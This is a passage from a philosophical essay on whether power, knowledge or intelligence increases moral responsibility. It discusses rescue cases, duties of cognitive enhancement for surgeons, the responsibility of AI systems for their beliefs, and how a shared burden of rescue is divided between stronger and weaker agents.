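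However, Mumford and Anjum's argument cannot establish when ability creates a duty. They claim only that when someone should do something, greater ability to do it brings greater responsibility. They leave the question of what anyone should do to moral and legal theory, and they accept that some good acts go beyond duty. They are also unsure of the basis for their claim: "What philosophical principle is behind this judgement, we are not sure."

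Their own examples suggest one. The strong swimmer is more likely to reach the man, would reach him sooner and would face less danger. Spider-Man could have stopped the burglar almost effortlessly, while somebody else might have failed or put themselves at risk. Singer's principle takes account of these differences in the chance of success, the benefit to the victim, and the effort and risk for the rescuer.

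### Duties that come from accepting a role

Perhaps power and duty only seem to belong together because people often acquire both through the same act of consent. *The Ethics of Omission* (2019) defends this view. A woman who is elected mayor gains both control of the city's budget and a duty to spend it in the public interest by accepting the office. The French representatives in 1793 also acquired their power and their duties by accepting office.

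We can test this explanation with cases where someone has the power or the role but not both. *The Ethics of Omission* includes *R v Stone and Dobinson*, an English criminal case from 1977. Stone and his partner Dobinson took his sister into their home and failed to get medical help for her as she grew too weak to leave her bed. Stone was almost blind and partly deaf, and Dobinson struggled with ordinary tasks. The Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld their manslaughter convictions because they had taken on her care, which gave them a demanding duty even though they had very little power.

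A stranger at a pond has the power to help but has not accepted any role. English criminal law generally does not punish such a person for letting somebody drown. The Americans in Buckwalter and Turri's seventh experiment seem to have viewed their own law similarly, since only 39% said Michael was legally obligated to save the girl when he could. But 83% of those who answered the moral question said he was morally obligated. Consent therefore explains legal duties to rescue better than it explains moral ones.

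Robichaud uses the idea of a role to explain what Spider-Man owes. He rejects utilitarianism, which would require anyone to become a superhero if doing so would do the most good, and turns to theories in which consequences are not the only thing that matters. Many of these theories hold that negative duties not to harm people are stronger than positive duties to help them. Peter Parker could fulfill some positive duties by becoming Spider-Man, but he could also do so through medical research. Since neither career violates a negative duty, he may choose either. Robichaud concludes that great power brings at most an obligation not to misuse it.

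That conclusion goes further than his argument allows. If Peter may give up crime-fighting because he could help people through research, he still has to help people somehow. Robichaud has shown only that Peter may choose how to help. The argument also concerns a choice of career, so it leaves open whether Peter, having chosen research, may walk past a burning building he could safely enter.

Okapal reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He notes that consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists all recognize some requirement to benefit others. For Kantians this is an imperfect duty, so people have some choice about how to fulfill it. The heroine of *She-Hulk* wants to fulfill it by being a good lawyer. Okapal thinks she cannot, because a super-powered attacker bursts into the courtroom during her closing argument, and she is the one who can protect everybody there. He seems right about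 the courtroom, but it does not follow that she must give up the law to look for attackers elsewhere.

Robichaud thinks that someone who chooses to be a superhero takes on duties to fight crime and help people in need. Morality can therefore require more good and more sacrifice from someone who accepts a role, and we may blame them more for failing people who were relying on them. Accepting a role does not loosen the rules against harm. Everyone has a negative duty not to beat suspects or break into their homes without good cause, and Batman's greater powers do not exempt him. Robichaud does not make these rules stricter for Batman than for a police officer, though a powerful agent has more opportunities to break them.

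### A limit set by the agent's own life

In another of Robichaud's cases, Jean Grey, a superhero who can move objects with her mind, is exhausted from a fight when her opponent knocks a bus full of passengers off a bridge. She could bring them to safety, but the effort would kill her. Robichaud thinks we would admire her for saving them and would not seriously blame her if she chose to live. If he is right, a sacrifice is not always obligatory, even when it would do a great deal of good.

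Most uses of power require sacrificing much less than a life, but the sacrifices add up. Rabinowitz's *With great power comes marginally more responsibility* accepts that power increases responsibility, but only up to a threshold that depends on how much using the power keeps people from other activities they value. Since the rest of us need not spend all our waking hours helping others, he finds it inconsistent to demand this of Spider-Man just because Spider-Man can save lives all day. Spider-Man may take time for friends and studies without feeling guilty. Rabinowitz recommends that comics learn from care ethics, a theory in which close relationships are central.

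How soon people reach Rabinowitz's limit depends on the kind of power they have. A billionaire can hire people to give money away and lose hardly any time, but Spider-Man cannot delegate his powers, so he has to carry out every rescue himself. The billionaire can therefore be required to do far more before reaching the limit, though they may still reach it eventually if giving more would mean abandoning projects that matter to them.

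The limit allows responsibility to increase much more than the word "marginally" suggests. If the limit is 200 hours a year for every agent, C must still do a thousand times as much good as A. On Rabinowitz's view, an agent may therefore have to do a great deal of good while making only a modest sacrifice.

It is less clear that the limit should depend only on the agent's own life. Suppose all three agents have worked their 200 hours and want to go home. In one more hour, A would save 0.005 people on average, while C would save five. If all that matters is what they would give up by staying, both may leave. But anyone who thought that Mulgan's fit doctor should not rest while patients were waiting will hesitate to let C go. So the limit may also have to depend on the stakes.

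### Does power need a principle of its own?

To find out whether power matters in itself, we can hold its usual effects constant. Suppose a child falls into a pond one meter deep, and compare a case where the only passer-by is an Olympic swimmer with one where the only passer-by cannot swim. Either could safely and easily wade in and pull the child out. The Olympic swimmer has much more power in the water, but it is hard to believe that he or she has a stronger duty to wade in, or deserves more blame for walking on.

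Mumford and Anjum could reply, correctly, that the two passers-by are equally able to perform this particular rescue. But then being "more able" to do something just means being likelier to succeed, or doing it faster, more safely or with less effort. A rule that requires us to prevent serious harm when the burden on us is reasonable already accounts for all of this. It gives C more duties than A, without an extra clause about power, because C can prevent more harm and can do so with less burden.

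The best evidence on the other side is another experiment by Trautmann and colleagues. According to PsyPost, 2,110 people in the United States and 923 in China read short stories about unethical behavior by someone of high or low social and economic status. In both countries, participants found the behavior less acceptable when the person had high status. The researchers varied status, not how much good the person could do, so participants seem to have held high-status people to a stricter standard because of their rank itself.

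But the participants also thought the behavior did more harm to society when a high-status person was responsible, and that it was a stronger sign of how that person would behave elsewhere. Under a general rule against causing harm, the more harmful act would already be worse. Part of the reaction may also come from a poor opinion of the rich. In a third experiment, 837 Americans judged how millionaires behaved in a study where they could share €100. Many thought millionaires should give the whole sum to a poor partner, but few believed they did. Almost half of the millionaires had given all of it.

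One rule applied to more options is therefore enough to explain the duties that power brings by itself. Roles and promises add other duties, but they can bind weak agents as well as strong ones. The rule does not generally make responsibility "directly proportionate" to power, which is what Churchill thought it was. C's duty is exactly a thousand times A's if both must give the same number of hours and each works at a constant rate. But when we counted each rescue separately and set the limit at eight hours, A did not have to save anyone and C had to save 10,000 people.

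Luke's version of the maxim also concerns what people have received. Perhaps the talented and the rich owe more because they did not earn all their advantages. PsyPost notes that people in different countries may disagree about how the wealthy became rich, which could affect how they judge them. Suppose two surgeons are equally skilled, but one trained at public expense and the other paid the full cost. If the first owes the public more, the reason must be the public's money, because both have the same power to help.

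## Does greater knowledge or intelligence raise the standard?

Knowledge affects what an agent owes in two ways. It gives the agent more options, as money and strength do. It also removes the excuses of ignorance and error, which money and strength do not. Two equally skilled surgeons have the same power to help, but the comparison is harder if one knows more than the other.

Gordon's *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion* (2024) illustrates the gain in options with a case from Carbonell's *What We Know and What We Owe* (2013). A man collapses on a railway platform, and the only bystander is a commuter who does not know CPR. The commuter takes a CPR course at work that day, and on the way home another man collapses, with nobody else nearby who is trained. Carbonell thinks the course has "triggered" an obligation that the commuter did not have that morning. Gordon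 adds that an app that times the chest compressions should have the same effect.

The general duty to prevent serious harm when one can do so with little sacrifice can explain this. The commuter had that duty all day, but it required CPR only in the evening. *The misplaced if not erroneous nature of many obligation attributions* (2025) defends the broader thesis that people's options depend first on what they know and do not know. If so, it would have been a mistake to tell the commuter in the morning that they ought to perform CPR.

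The way knowledge removes excuses is easier to see when people have the same options. Suppose a pharmacist and a plumber each pour grapefruit juice for a guest who has just mentioned taking a medicine that the juice makes dangerous. Both could have poured water just as easily, but only the plumber can honestly claim not to have known about the danger.

In *Does intelligence imply obligation*, a reader of AskPhilosophers asks whether people with a better understanding must use it to help society, whether they should meet a stricter standard for harmful behavior, and whether they must think further ahead. One can consistently answer yes to some of these questions and no to others. The pharmacist should have foreseen the harm to the guest, but it does not follow that he or she must spend weekends advising strangers about their medicines.

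### Foreseeing more

We usually hold people responsible for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen, so an agent with better foresight is responsible for more. How much an agent should try to foresee is less clear. Vanderheiden (2016) notes that people encounter an enormous amount of information every day, some of which connects their own actions to harm done to distant strangers. Because human minds can process only so much, people can't reasonably be expected to respond to every call for help. But Vanderheiden argues that they can't refuse to listen either, and that they have a limited obligation to inform themselves and others about their part in harmful social practices.

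The limit in this argument comes from human mental capacity, so an agent that could absorb a thousand reports while a person read one would lose much of the excuse for ignorance. Pongiglione (2021) argues in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* that we cannot expect the same knowledge of everyone, or expect non-experts to know what only an expert can fully understand. Experts cannot excuse their own ignorance of such things in the same way.

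Hartford, in *How Much Should a Person Know*, explains why it is hard to decide how demanding a duty to be informed should be. Philosophers widely agree that what an agent ought to know depends partly on the information available, which would make us more to blame for our ignorance than ever, since so much is now available. Hartford thinks this standard is often right for a single case but too demanding overall, and that a duty that is reasonable overall requires too little in single cases. If it takes ten minutes to find out how a company made a shirt, we can reasonably expect that of someone buying one shirt, but doing the same for everything in the house would be a great deal of work.

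Greater intelligence would cut the ten minutes to a few seconds, but it would not reduce the work of responding to what the agent found out. An agent also cannot always avoid that work by choosing not to look. *You Oughta Know* (Licon, 2025) argues that some people have a duty to acquire knowledge that they avoid because they expect it to move them to act rightly.

Foresight can also justify risking harm. A trained rescuer who cracks a rib while giving chest compressions knows that the injury is worth risking to save a life. An untrained person who pressed just as hard without knowing why would risk the same injury but lack that justification.

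### Fewer excuses for mistakes

Vincent (2011), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Responsibility*, discusses capacitarianism, the idea that responsibility tracks mental capacity. This idea explains why children and people with dementia are less than fully responsible, and why people regain responsibility when they recover from mental illness. Vincent asks whether responsibility also tracks "hypercapacity", meaning mental capacity beyond the normal human range. Current legal standards assume an upper limit on human capacities, so they do not answer this question.

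The familiar examples of children and people with dementia don't show whether responsibility keeps rising with capacity above the normal range. They lack something that a fully responsible adult has, but this is equally consistent with responsibility levelling off once an agent has enough capacity and with it continuing to rise. According to *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, most claims that enhanced people would be more responsible rely on the idea that it continues to rise.

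Ordinary judgments about mistakes give some support to the view that the standard keeps rising with knowledge or intelligence. We forgive an error if a careful person with the agent's abilities could easily have made it. A trainee may therefore be excused for misreading a difficult scan when an experienced radiologist would not be. But the effect of greater ability depends on the task. A brilliant scientist and a person of average intelligence are equally to blame for leaving scissors within a toddler's reach, because the danger is obvious to both.

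### Must a surgeon take a drug that improves performance?

Cognitive enhancement means improving a person's mental abilities beyond what is needed to treat an illness. The debate has focused on drugs such as modafinil, which treats the sleep disorder narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), which treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Vincent imagines an operation that succeeds 30% of the time for most surgeons and 50% of the time for a few exceptional ones. A drug with no bad side effects would raise an average surgeon's rate to 50%. Vincent suggests that if the patient were the reader's own child, and the operation failed after the surgeon refused the drug, the reader would feel that the surgeon had not done everything that could reasonably be expected. Many parents would feel this, but many would also want the surgeon to cancel a vacation for their child, so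 the feeling does not prove that the surgeon has a duty to take the drug.

In *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties*, Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014) argue from duties that people already accept. Surgeons did not have to use antiseptic techniques, such as washing hands with carbolic acid, when the techniques were new and unproven. Once the techniques were proven, cheap and widely available, surgeons were obliged to use them. Professionals must also give up personal time, and often sleep, for continuing education.

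Antiseptics do not affect the brain, so Santoni de Sio and colleagues add the example of drivers with epilepsy or diabetes. Society expects these drivers to take medicines that act on their brains, and the legal justification is other people's safety, not the drivers' own health. They also cite a 2009 fatigue guide from Queensland Health, an Australian health authority, which suggested that surgeons could take up to 400 milligrams of caffeine, about five or six cups of coffee. The guide preferred caffeine to modafinil because it was cheaper and easier to obtain. If those were the only reasons, a later guide might recommend modafinil once it became cheaper and easier to obtain.

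These examples support two different duties. The epileptic driver takes medicine to avoid being unusually dangerous, and the tired surgeon drinks coffee to get back to normal. Neither shows that a rested surgeon with an average success rate must become exceptional. A writer on the BMJ's medical ethics blog makes this distinction, suggesting that surgeons must not fall below a reasonable minimum of mental functioning but need not function as well as they can. Antiseptics and continuing education are better evidence for a duty to improve, because they raised what counted as normal practice. They are also much less intrusive than a drug that alters the brain.

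In *Who Should Enhance* (2014), Santoni de Sio, Robichaud and Vincent base the duty to enhance on a principle they call Easy and Safe Beneficence. It holds that an agent should reduce the suffering of those who depend on it if it can do so through an easy, safe and permissible action. This resembles Singer's principle but covers only an agent's dependents. They argue that an enhancement drug would not defeat the purpose of surgery, which is to heal people, but could defeat the purpose of an exam that tests whether students can work without help.

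They limit the duty to drugs that are known to be safe and effective, and to cases where nothing else would have the same benefit, such as when no rested colleague can take over. They concede that modafinil did not meet the first condition. Some studies had cast doubt on whether such drugs prevent the mental effects of fatigue, and no one had shown that they restore the physical coordination that tired people lose.

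### Risk, consent and pressure

Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent accept that the long-term effects of these drugs are not well enough understood, but reply that doctors had already been prescribing methylphenidate to children for more than two decades, so society must regard the risk as fairly low. But those children had a diagnosis and took the drug for their own benefit. Even if the risk was reasonable for them, it may be wrong to demand that a healthy surgeon take it for someone else's sake.

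Consent is a separate problem, because a surgeon might object to the drug even if it were perfectly safe. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that morality can alienate people from their own values if it requires them to do whatever benefits others. *Who Should Enhance* compares surgeons who take pride in working unaided to mountaineers who refuse extra oxygen. It replies that surgery is already physically and mentally taxing, and that few people would object if surgeons had to run on a treadmill from time to time to prevent errors. For surgeons with moral or religious objections, it suggests referring the patient to a willing colleague. This doesn't solve the problem, because the duty to take the drug arises only when no colleague can take over.

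A surgeon may have a duty to take a drug even though nobody is allowed to force them to. So even if the law protected "cognitive liberty", a proposed right against interference with one's mind, refusing the drug could still be wrong. Competition could also put pressure on surgeons, because if some took the drug, their colleagues might feel they had to take it too. Santoni de Sio, Robichaud and Vincent think the benefits outweigh this loss of freedom, since we already let professionals compete by working longer hours or buying expensive equipment. But if a hospital could count on its surgeons to take modafinil, it would have less reason to hire enough of them, and the emergencies to which the duty was supposed to be limited could become routine.

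Courts have further reasons to hesitate. Goold and Maslen concluded that negligence law in England and Wales could not require tired surgeons to take such drugs, largely because of doubts about effectiveness and side effects (*Must the Surgeon Take the Pill?*, 2014, as reported by Santoni de Sio and colleagues). They allowed that safe and effective drugs might create a duty in some emergencies. In a companion article, *Obliging Surgeons to Enhance* (2014), they argued that a patient would also struggle to prove that the surgeon's failure to take the drug caused the harm.

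On Vincent's figures, the problem of proof could remain even with a reliable drug. Of every 100 operations, 70 fail without the drug and 50 fail with it. If the drug never turns a success into a failure, it would have prevented 20 of the 70 failures, or about 29%. A patient who sues for negligence normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened with the drug, but any one of these 70 operations would probably have failed anyway. The surgeon's moral position is different, because the surgeon decides before the operation, when the drug would still improve every patient's chances.

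### What does an enhanced surgeon owe?

The University of Oxford's *Research Questions*, which describes a project on enhancement and responsibility, asks whether voluntarily taking the drug would raise the standard of care for the surgeon, and whether authorities could punish a surgeon for falling below the higher standard.

Gordon reports that Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber (2015) put questions of this sort to lay people. People generally agree that the responsibility of children and dementia patients depends on their capacity, but in the preliminary results participants saw no obvious link between taking enhancers and having more responsibility. One possible explanation is that abilities gained from a drug do not seem to belong to the person. Maslen and colleagues reply that this objection applies at most to unnatural, external means of enhancement, which Gordon takes to mean devices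 such as brain-computer interfaces, not drugs. Gordon adds that even a device can become part of someone's mind if it is well enough integrated with their thinking, though philosophers dispute this.

Whether an ability is the agent's own matters more for praise than for duty. We might admire a surgeon's concentration less if it came from a pill, but the patient needs it either way. Likewise, the man on the platform needs properly timed compressions whether the rescuer learned the timing in a course or gets it from an app.

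The higher standard would still be limited. Half of the enhanced surgeon's operations fail, but a surgeon who worked carefully has done nothing wrong in those cases. The surgeon has lost only the excuse of being too tired to notice a mistake. That excuse returns when the drug wears off, though a surgeon who then starts another operation without needing to may be at fault for starting it.

The philosopher Michael Sandel worries that enhancement would cause an "explosion" of responsibility that would burden enhanced people. Gordon replies that the abilities that create new responsibilities also make them easier to fulfill. An off-duty bomb disposal expert may have to disarm a bomb that other passers-by could leave alone, but knows how to do it. This is convincing for one bomb, but if there were a bomb on every street, the expert would have no time for anything else, despite being able to disarm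 any of them. Gordon has shown that enhanced people could meet their responsibilities, but hasn't shown that doing so would leave them much time for their own lives.

### Artificial agents and less limited reasoning

Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, apply to machines the idea that greater capability removes excuses. People's reasoning and memory are limited and prone to error ("bounded rationality"). When they have too much information and too little time, they rely on shortcuts, including stereotypes. Some philosophers conclude that people are not always responsible for the resulting beliefs, because "ought" implies "can".

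Ma and Valton repeat an argument from Ma's earlier work that this excuse applies less well to artificial agents. They process information faster, remember more and are less prone to many reasoning errors, such as ignoring how common something is in the population. If responsibility increases as these limits shrink, artificial agents could be more responsible for their beliefs than people are. Ma and Valton also speculate that artificial agents might have stronger duties to believe things. We don't expect people to work out everything that follows from their beliefs, but we might expect more of a machine with much greater processing power.

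One of their examples is COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanors, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted one. A judge who made the same error might blame haste or a heavy caseload, but those excuses don't apply to an algorithm.

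But an agent needs an excuse only if it could otherwise be responsible. A pocket calculator is never tired or hurried, but it is not to blame for anything. Ma and Valton use "belief" broadly, for roughly any state that disposes a system to reason and act as if something were true, and a system can be in such a state without being a responsible agent. They accept that the AI of their time lacked the kind of agency responsibility requires, and that its designers or the people deploying it were generally responsible. They think this may change if AI becomes more autonomous, though more speed and memory would not be enough to change it.

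Even for a responsible agent, fewer limits do not always mean more responsibility, because limits excuse only the errors they cause. A judge who had a week to study Borden's file could not blame haste, and would be no less responsible for a careless verdict than a machine that read it in a second. Speed and memory also do not guarantee accurate information. A machine that reasoned perfectly from biased police records could reach a false conclusion and still have the excuse of ignorance, unless it could have detected the bias. Ma and Valton acknowledge in a note that AI systems often use shortcuts of their own, such as considering only some of the relevant cases.

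Many philosophers doubt that people can choose what to believe. Ma and Valton also suggest that an artificial agent might have more control over its beliefs, because it could delete information from its memory. But deleting evidence is different from deciding what to conclude from the evidence that remains. A person who burns an unwelcome letter, for example, removes evidence but does not directly choose what to believe.

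The argument works better when applied to the people who use these systems. Ma and Valton note that emergency doctors can use medical algorithms to form more accurate beliefs under severe time pressure. A doctor with a reliable program that checks for dangerous drug combinations in a second can no longer use lack of time as an excuse for not checking, whether or not the program itself is responsible for anything.

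### More good, or only more care?

The pharmacist with the grapefruit juice owed the guest more care than the plumber did, and could have met that duty by pouring water instead. The commuter who had learned CPR had a duty to rescue a stranger. So knowledge can raise the care an agent owes by removing excuses, but it raises how much good the agent must do only when it gives the agent a better option that is not too burdensome.

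A doctor trapped under rubble may know how to save someone across the room, but if she cannot reach them, she owes them no more than anyone else trapped there does. In other cases, knowledge increases how much good an agent should do without increasing the sacrifice. Suppose two people each have to give $1,000 to charity, and only one knows that a certain charity would save ten times as many lives with the money as the others. If both give to one of the less effective charities, only the uninformed donor has an excuse, because the informed donor knew the same $1,000 could do far more good.

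An agent that makes no avoidable mistakes cannot be more careful, but it could still use its knowledge to do more good as long as people need help. A surgeon who has operated attentively has given the patient all the care that was due. Whether the surgeon must then stay for the next patient depends on how much good is enough, a question that surgeons cannot answer from medical knowledge.

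## How should a shared burden be divided between stronger and weaker agents?

A surgeon deciding whether to stay for the next patient may have colleagues who could operate instead. When several agents could meet the same need, we have to decide who should act as well as how much good is enough. David Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, cites studies showing that somebody who collapses in the street is more likely to get help when one person is nearby than when six are. Bystanders take each other's inaction as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong, and if the victim dies, nobody in particular is responsible.

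Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, describes two ways to settle who should act when several people could. An authority such as a police officer can assign tasks, or people can follow a shared norm about who should act. One such norm, the capacity principle, holds that a task should fall to those most able to carry it out. Under this principle, if a child is drowning off a crowded beach, the strongest swimmer should go in.

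The principle works best for tasks that one agent should do alone. Miller notes that several rescuers who jump into a river will get in each other's way, so they need to choose the strongest swimmer. If the water is fast but shallow, they would do better to form a human chain. The strongest person might still take the most dangerous place in it, but the others could no longer excuse themselves on the grounds that somebody else is stronger.

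### The most effective rescuer and the lowest cost

"Most able" can mean most likely to succeed, or able to succeed with the least sacrifice. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) quotes a 2001 article in which Miller distinguishes the two with the example of a strong but fearful swimmer, who is an effective rescuer but would suffer considerable distress during the rescue.

Suppose the fearful swimmer would save the child 95 times out of 100, and a calm, slightly weaker swimmer 94 times. It seems too much to insist that the fearful swimmer go for one extra percentage point. But if the calm swimmer would succeed only half the time, the fearful one should go despite his distress. Miller concludes that we have to weigh effectiveness against the burden on each rescuer before we can say who has the greatest capacity in the morally relevant sense. The capacity principle does not specify how much distress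 an extra percentage point would justify.

*The Capacity to Aid* replies that a person's capacity to help does not depend on how burdensome helping would be. Fear reduces a swimmer's capacity if it might make him freeze in the water, but not if it only makes the rescue unpleasant. In one of the paper's cases, two people could save a child equally well, but one is wearing a swimsuit and the other is wearing work clothes that would be ruined. The paper holds that they have the same capacity and equally strong obligations.

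If a person in a suit or a person in a swimsuit were alone on a beach with a drowning child, either would have to attempt a rescue, since nobody may let a child drown to save a suit. When both are there, the person in the swimsuit should go, because ruining the suit would do nothing for the child. Capability and burden are therefore different things, but we need to consider both when choosing a rescuer.

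### What the capacity principle leaves out

Miller has two objections to relying on capacity alone. The first is that it ignores who caused the problem. Suppose Agent B carelessly poisons a village's well, and Agent C works a hundred times as fast as B. If capacity alone determined who should act, C would have to clean the well and B would not have to help.

His second objection is that the principle ignores how some agents became able and others unable. If two neighbors had the same opportunities and only one took the trouble to learn first aid, the principle would require that neighbor to help in every emergency and would permanently exempt the other because they had neglected to learn.

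But a state's weakness can come from deliberate policy rather than neglect. Miller observes that a state's capacity to stop atrocities abroad depends heavily on its past decisions about its armed forces. Switzerland designed its military purely for national defense, and the constitutions of Germany and Japan narrowly limit military action. Miller thinks states can defend such policies as exercises of self-determination. He asks whether these countries could contribute in another way, such as by paying more toward reconstruction after an intervention.

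Miller therefore treats capacity as one of six considerations in deciding who must put a bad situation right. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, lists the other five: whether the agent caused the harm, is morally to blame for it, is responsible for the outcome in a wider sense that does not require blame, benefited from it, or belongs to the same community as the victims.

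Dzah wants capacity to take priority, so that when a state cannot repair an injustice it committed, the duty passes to states that can. Brooks, by contrast, worries in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that Miller's theory could let states that caused suffering escape the duty to remedy it.

We can meet much of both concerns by deciding separately who cleans the well and who pays for it. C should clean the well now, because people are drinking from it, and B should repay C for its time. If B is bankrupt, C will have to bear the cost. That is unfair to C, but leaving the well poisoned would be much worse for the villagers.

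### Three ways to divide 1,000 rescues

Suppose agents A, B and C learn that 1,000 people will die this year unless somebody saves them. No one is to blame for the problem. As before, each agent has 2,000 hours, in which A could save 10 people, B 100 and C 10,000. The table shows what each rule requires, with numbers of people rounded.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | People left to die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
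| Equal shares | 10 people, 2,000 hours | 100 people, 2,000 hours | 333 people, 67 hours | 557 |
| Shares in proportion to capability | 1 person, 200 hours | 10 people, 200 hours | 989 people, 198 hours | 0 |
| The ablest does it all | 0 | 0 | 1,000 people, 200 hours | 0 |

A and B cannot complete equal shares of about 333 people, which would take A roughly 33 years and B roughly three. Since "ought" implies "can", A and B owe only what they can manage, which takes up their whole year. C finishes its share in less than two weeks of full-time work. More than half of the people die even though every agent has done all that the rule can require.

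Dividing the work in proportion to capability saves everyone. The three agents can save 10,110 people between them, so the required share for each is about 9.9% of what it could do. They also work for about the same time, but only because they all have 2,000 hours available. If C had only 1,000 hours, it would work for 196 of them, while A and B would each work for 391.

When the ablest agent, C, does everything, C works only about two hours longer than under proportional shares, and A and B are each spared about 200 hours. This is the best of the three rules if we only want to keep the total burden low, since it takes 200 hours of work altogether, while proportional sharing takes almost 600.

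It also leaves one agent with all the work. Miller worries that under norms of this kind, some states would be expected to intervene more often than others and to bear much heavier burdens. Ten emergencies of this size would use up C's whole year while A and B did nothing. But proportional shares would hardly help C, because A and B can do so little of the work. Anyone who wants A and B to take part has to argue that this is fair, even though their 400 hours of work would save C only two hours.

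Sharing is more useful when the agents are closer in ability. If C had a colleague who worked half as fast, the two could save 1,000 people by working 133 hours each, which would spare C a third of its work.

### What happens when one agent defaults?

These calculations assume that everyone cooperates. In *The demands of beneficence*, the philosopher Liam Murphy (1993) argues that when some agents don't, the rest owe no more than they would have owed if everyone had. Under his "compliance condition", a principle of beneficence should not demand more of an agent when others are expected to comply less. His own principle requires each agent to do the most good it can, but only up to the level of sacrifice that full compliance would have required.

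Suppose the three agents have agreed on proportional shares and one does nothing. This table compares Murphy's view with a rule that requires the others to do everything they can.

| Agent that defaults | Deaths if the others do only their shares | Deaths if the others do all they can | Extra work for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 12 minutes for C |
| B | 10 | 0 | 2 hours for C |
| C | 989 | 890 | 1,800 hours each for A and B |

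Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that the complaint about excessive demands does little more than endorse the status quo. He thinks utilitarianism's real fault is that it makes unfair demands on those who comply when others do not. His own principle therefore allows large sacrifices. If 10,110 people needed saving, a proportional share would take up each agent's entire year, and the principle would still permit that demand.

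His principle also needs a rule for dividing the work, and the choice of rule can greatly change what each agent must do. If the rule followed the agents' own agreement, and they had agreed that C would do everything, the fair shares of A and B would be zero. If C then did nothing, A and B could let all 1,000 people die without having failed to do their shares.

The case where A defaults is the hardest for Murphy. C has worked its 198 hours, one person is still in danger, and C could save them in 12 minutes. Murphy argues that C may go home because C should not have to suffer for A's failure. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) replies that the people in need should not have to suffer for it either, and that they would suffer far more. That reply seems decisive when 12 minutes of C's time would save a life.

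Murphy's view is more attractive when C defaults. A would have to give up another 1,800 hours to save nine people, and many of us would hesitate to demand that. But we might hesitate just as much if C had died instead of shirking, when no one would have treated A unfairly. So we may be objecting to the size of the burden, an objection Murphy dismisses.

### Who treats whom unfairly?

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts that it is unfair for conscientious people to do more than their share, but blames this on the people who default rather than on the principle that others should step in. Defaulters wrong both the people they fail to rescue and those who have to do the work they left.

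In one of Finley's cases, three children are drowning near two swimmers. The stronger swimmer could save two children as easily as the weaker could save one, so the stronger should save two and the weaker should save one. The stronger swimmer does nothing. The weaker swimmer saves two with tremendous effort, but the third drowns. Finley holds that only the stronger swimmer has wronged this child, because the weaker swimmer did everything possible. If the weaker swimmer had saved only one child, both swimmers would have wronged the other two.

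How much the weaker swimmer had to do depended partly on what they could expect from the stronger one. Finley notes that "expect" has two meanings here. We can expect someone to save two children, meaning that they ought to, and also expect them to save none, meaning that we predict they won't. If the weaker swimmer predicts that the stronger one won't help, the weaker swimmer must do more, but the stronger one still owes just as much.

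This partly answers the philosopher L. J. Cohen, who worried that people will be more tempted to default if they know others will make up for them. Those who default are still at fault, because the duty is still theirs. Finley admits to having no answer if Cohen only meant that people will in fact be tempted.

A defaulter may also say that their help would have made no difference to anyone else's burden. Suppose six children are drowning, and each of three equally strong swimmers can save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three children and the others save none. Each idle swimmer can point out that if they had helped and the other had not, the first swimmer would still have had to save three.

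Finley replies with a case in which two people each hold one ingredient of an antidote that needs both. If one offers theirs and the other refuses, only the one who refuses is to blame when the patient dies. If both refuse, both are to blame, even though neither could have saved the patient alone. In the same way, the two idle swimmers together placed an extra burden on the first swimmer, and each was unwilling to do their part.

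On this view, a weak agent can treat a strong one unfairly, but usually only slightly. If A doesn't contribute, C has to spend 12 more minutes on rescues, whereas if C doesn't, A and B are left with more rescues than they could complete in a year. The strong agent's share matters most to both the people in need and the other rescuers.

Finley accepts that morality can require only so much sacrifice, but does not say exactly how much extra work rescuers must take on. Finley is inclined to think that the unfairness should affect any compensation the defaulters owe, but not weaken the duty to step in. A could therefore owe C compensation for its 12 minutes, but C could not leave somebody to die because A was unlikely to provide it.

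Governments also argue about how to divide a shared burden. After more than 300 people died when a migrant ship sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, Italy sent its navy to search for and rescue migrants. It later asked the rest of the European Union to help pay. Finley interprets the request as a sign that Italy thought it unfair to bear the whole burden, and suggests that the other members agreed. The EU's border agency replaced the Italian program with one that critics accused of focusing on border control. Thousands more people died or disappeared at sea.

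In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) agrees with Murphy in most cases but makes an exception. He asks what a country should do if others break a fair agreement to cut emissions. He rejects cutting less than the agreement requires, because the country would be inflicting harm and could set off a race to the bottom. He also rejects a duty to cut more, because that would be unfair and would encourage others to do even less. But he thinks a duty to cut more might apply if the world were about to pass a tipping point and suffer an environmental disaster.

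With emissions, it may be possible to tell an ordinary shortfall from a disaster. That is much harder with rescues, because a particular person is left to die whenever someone fails to do their share. If the stakes can outweigh fairness between countries, it is hard to see why they could not also outweigh 12 minutes of unfairness to C.

### Does leverage give a company responsibility?

Large companies can sometimes stop abuses they did not commit, by pressuring a supplier or a government. John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights from 2005 to 2011, denied that this power alone makes them responsible for stopping those abuses.

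According to an account from York University, Ruggie argued that a company's size, resources and power do not determine its responsibilities. If they did, people could call on big corporations to protect human rights everywhere, even where the companies had no connection to the abuse, on the assumption that "can implies ought". He also thought that a standard based on influence would be vague and hard to apply, and that companies and governments could game it. A government might, for instance, neglect its own duties and point to a rich mining company that could build the schools.

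Outside the UN, his objections prompted the leaders of the group drafting ISO 26000, an international guide to social responsibility, to rewrite its passages on influence and leverage.

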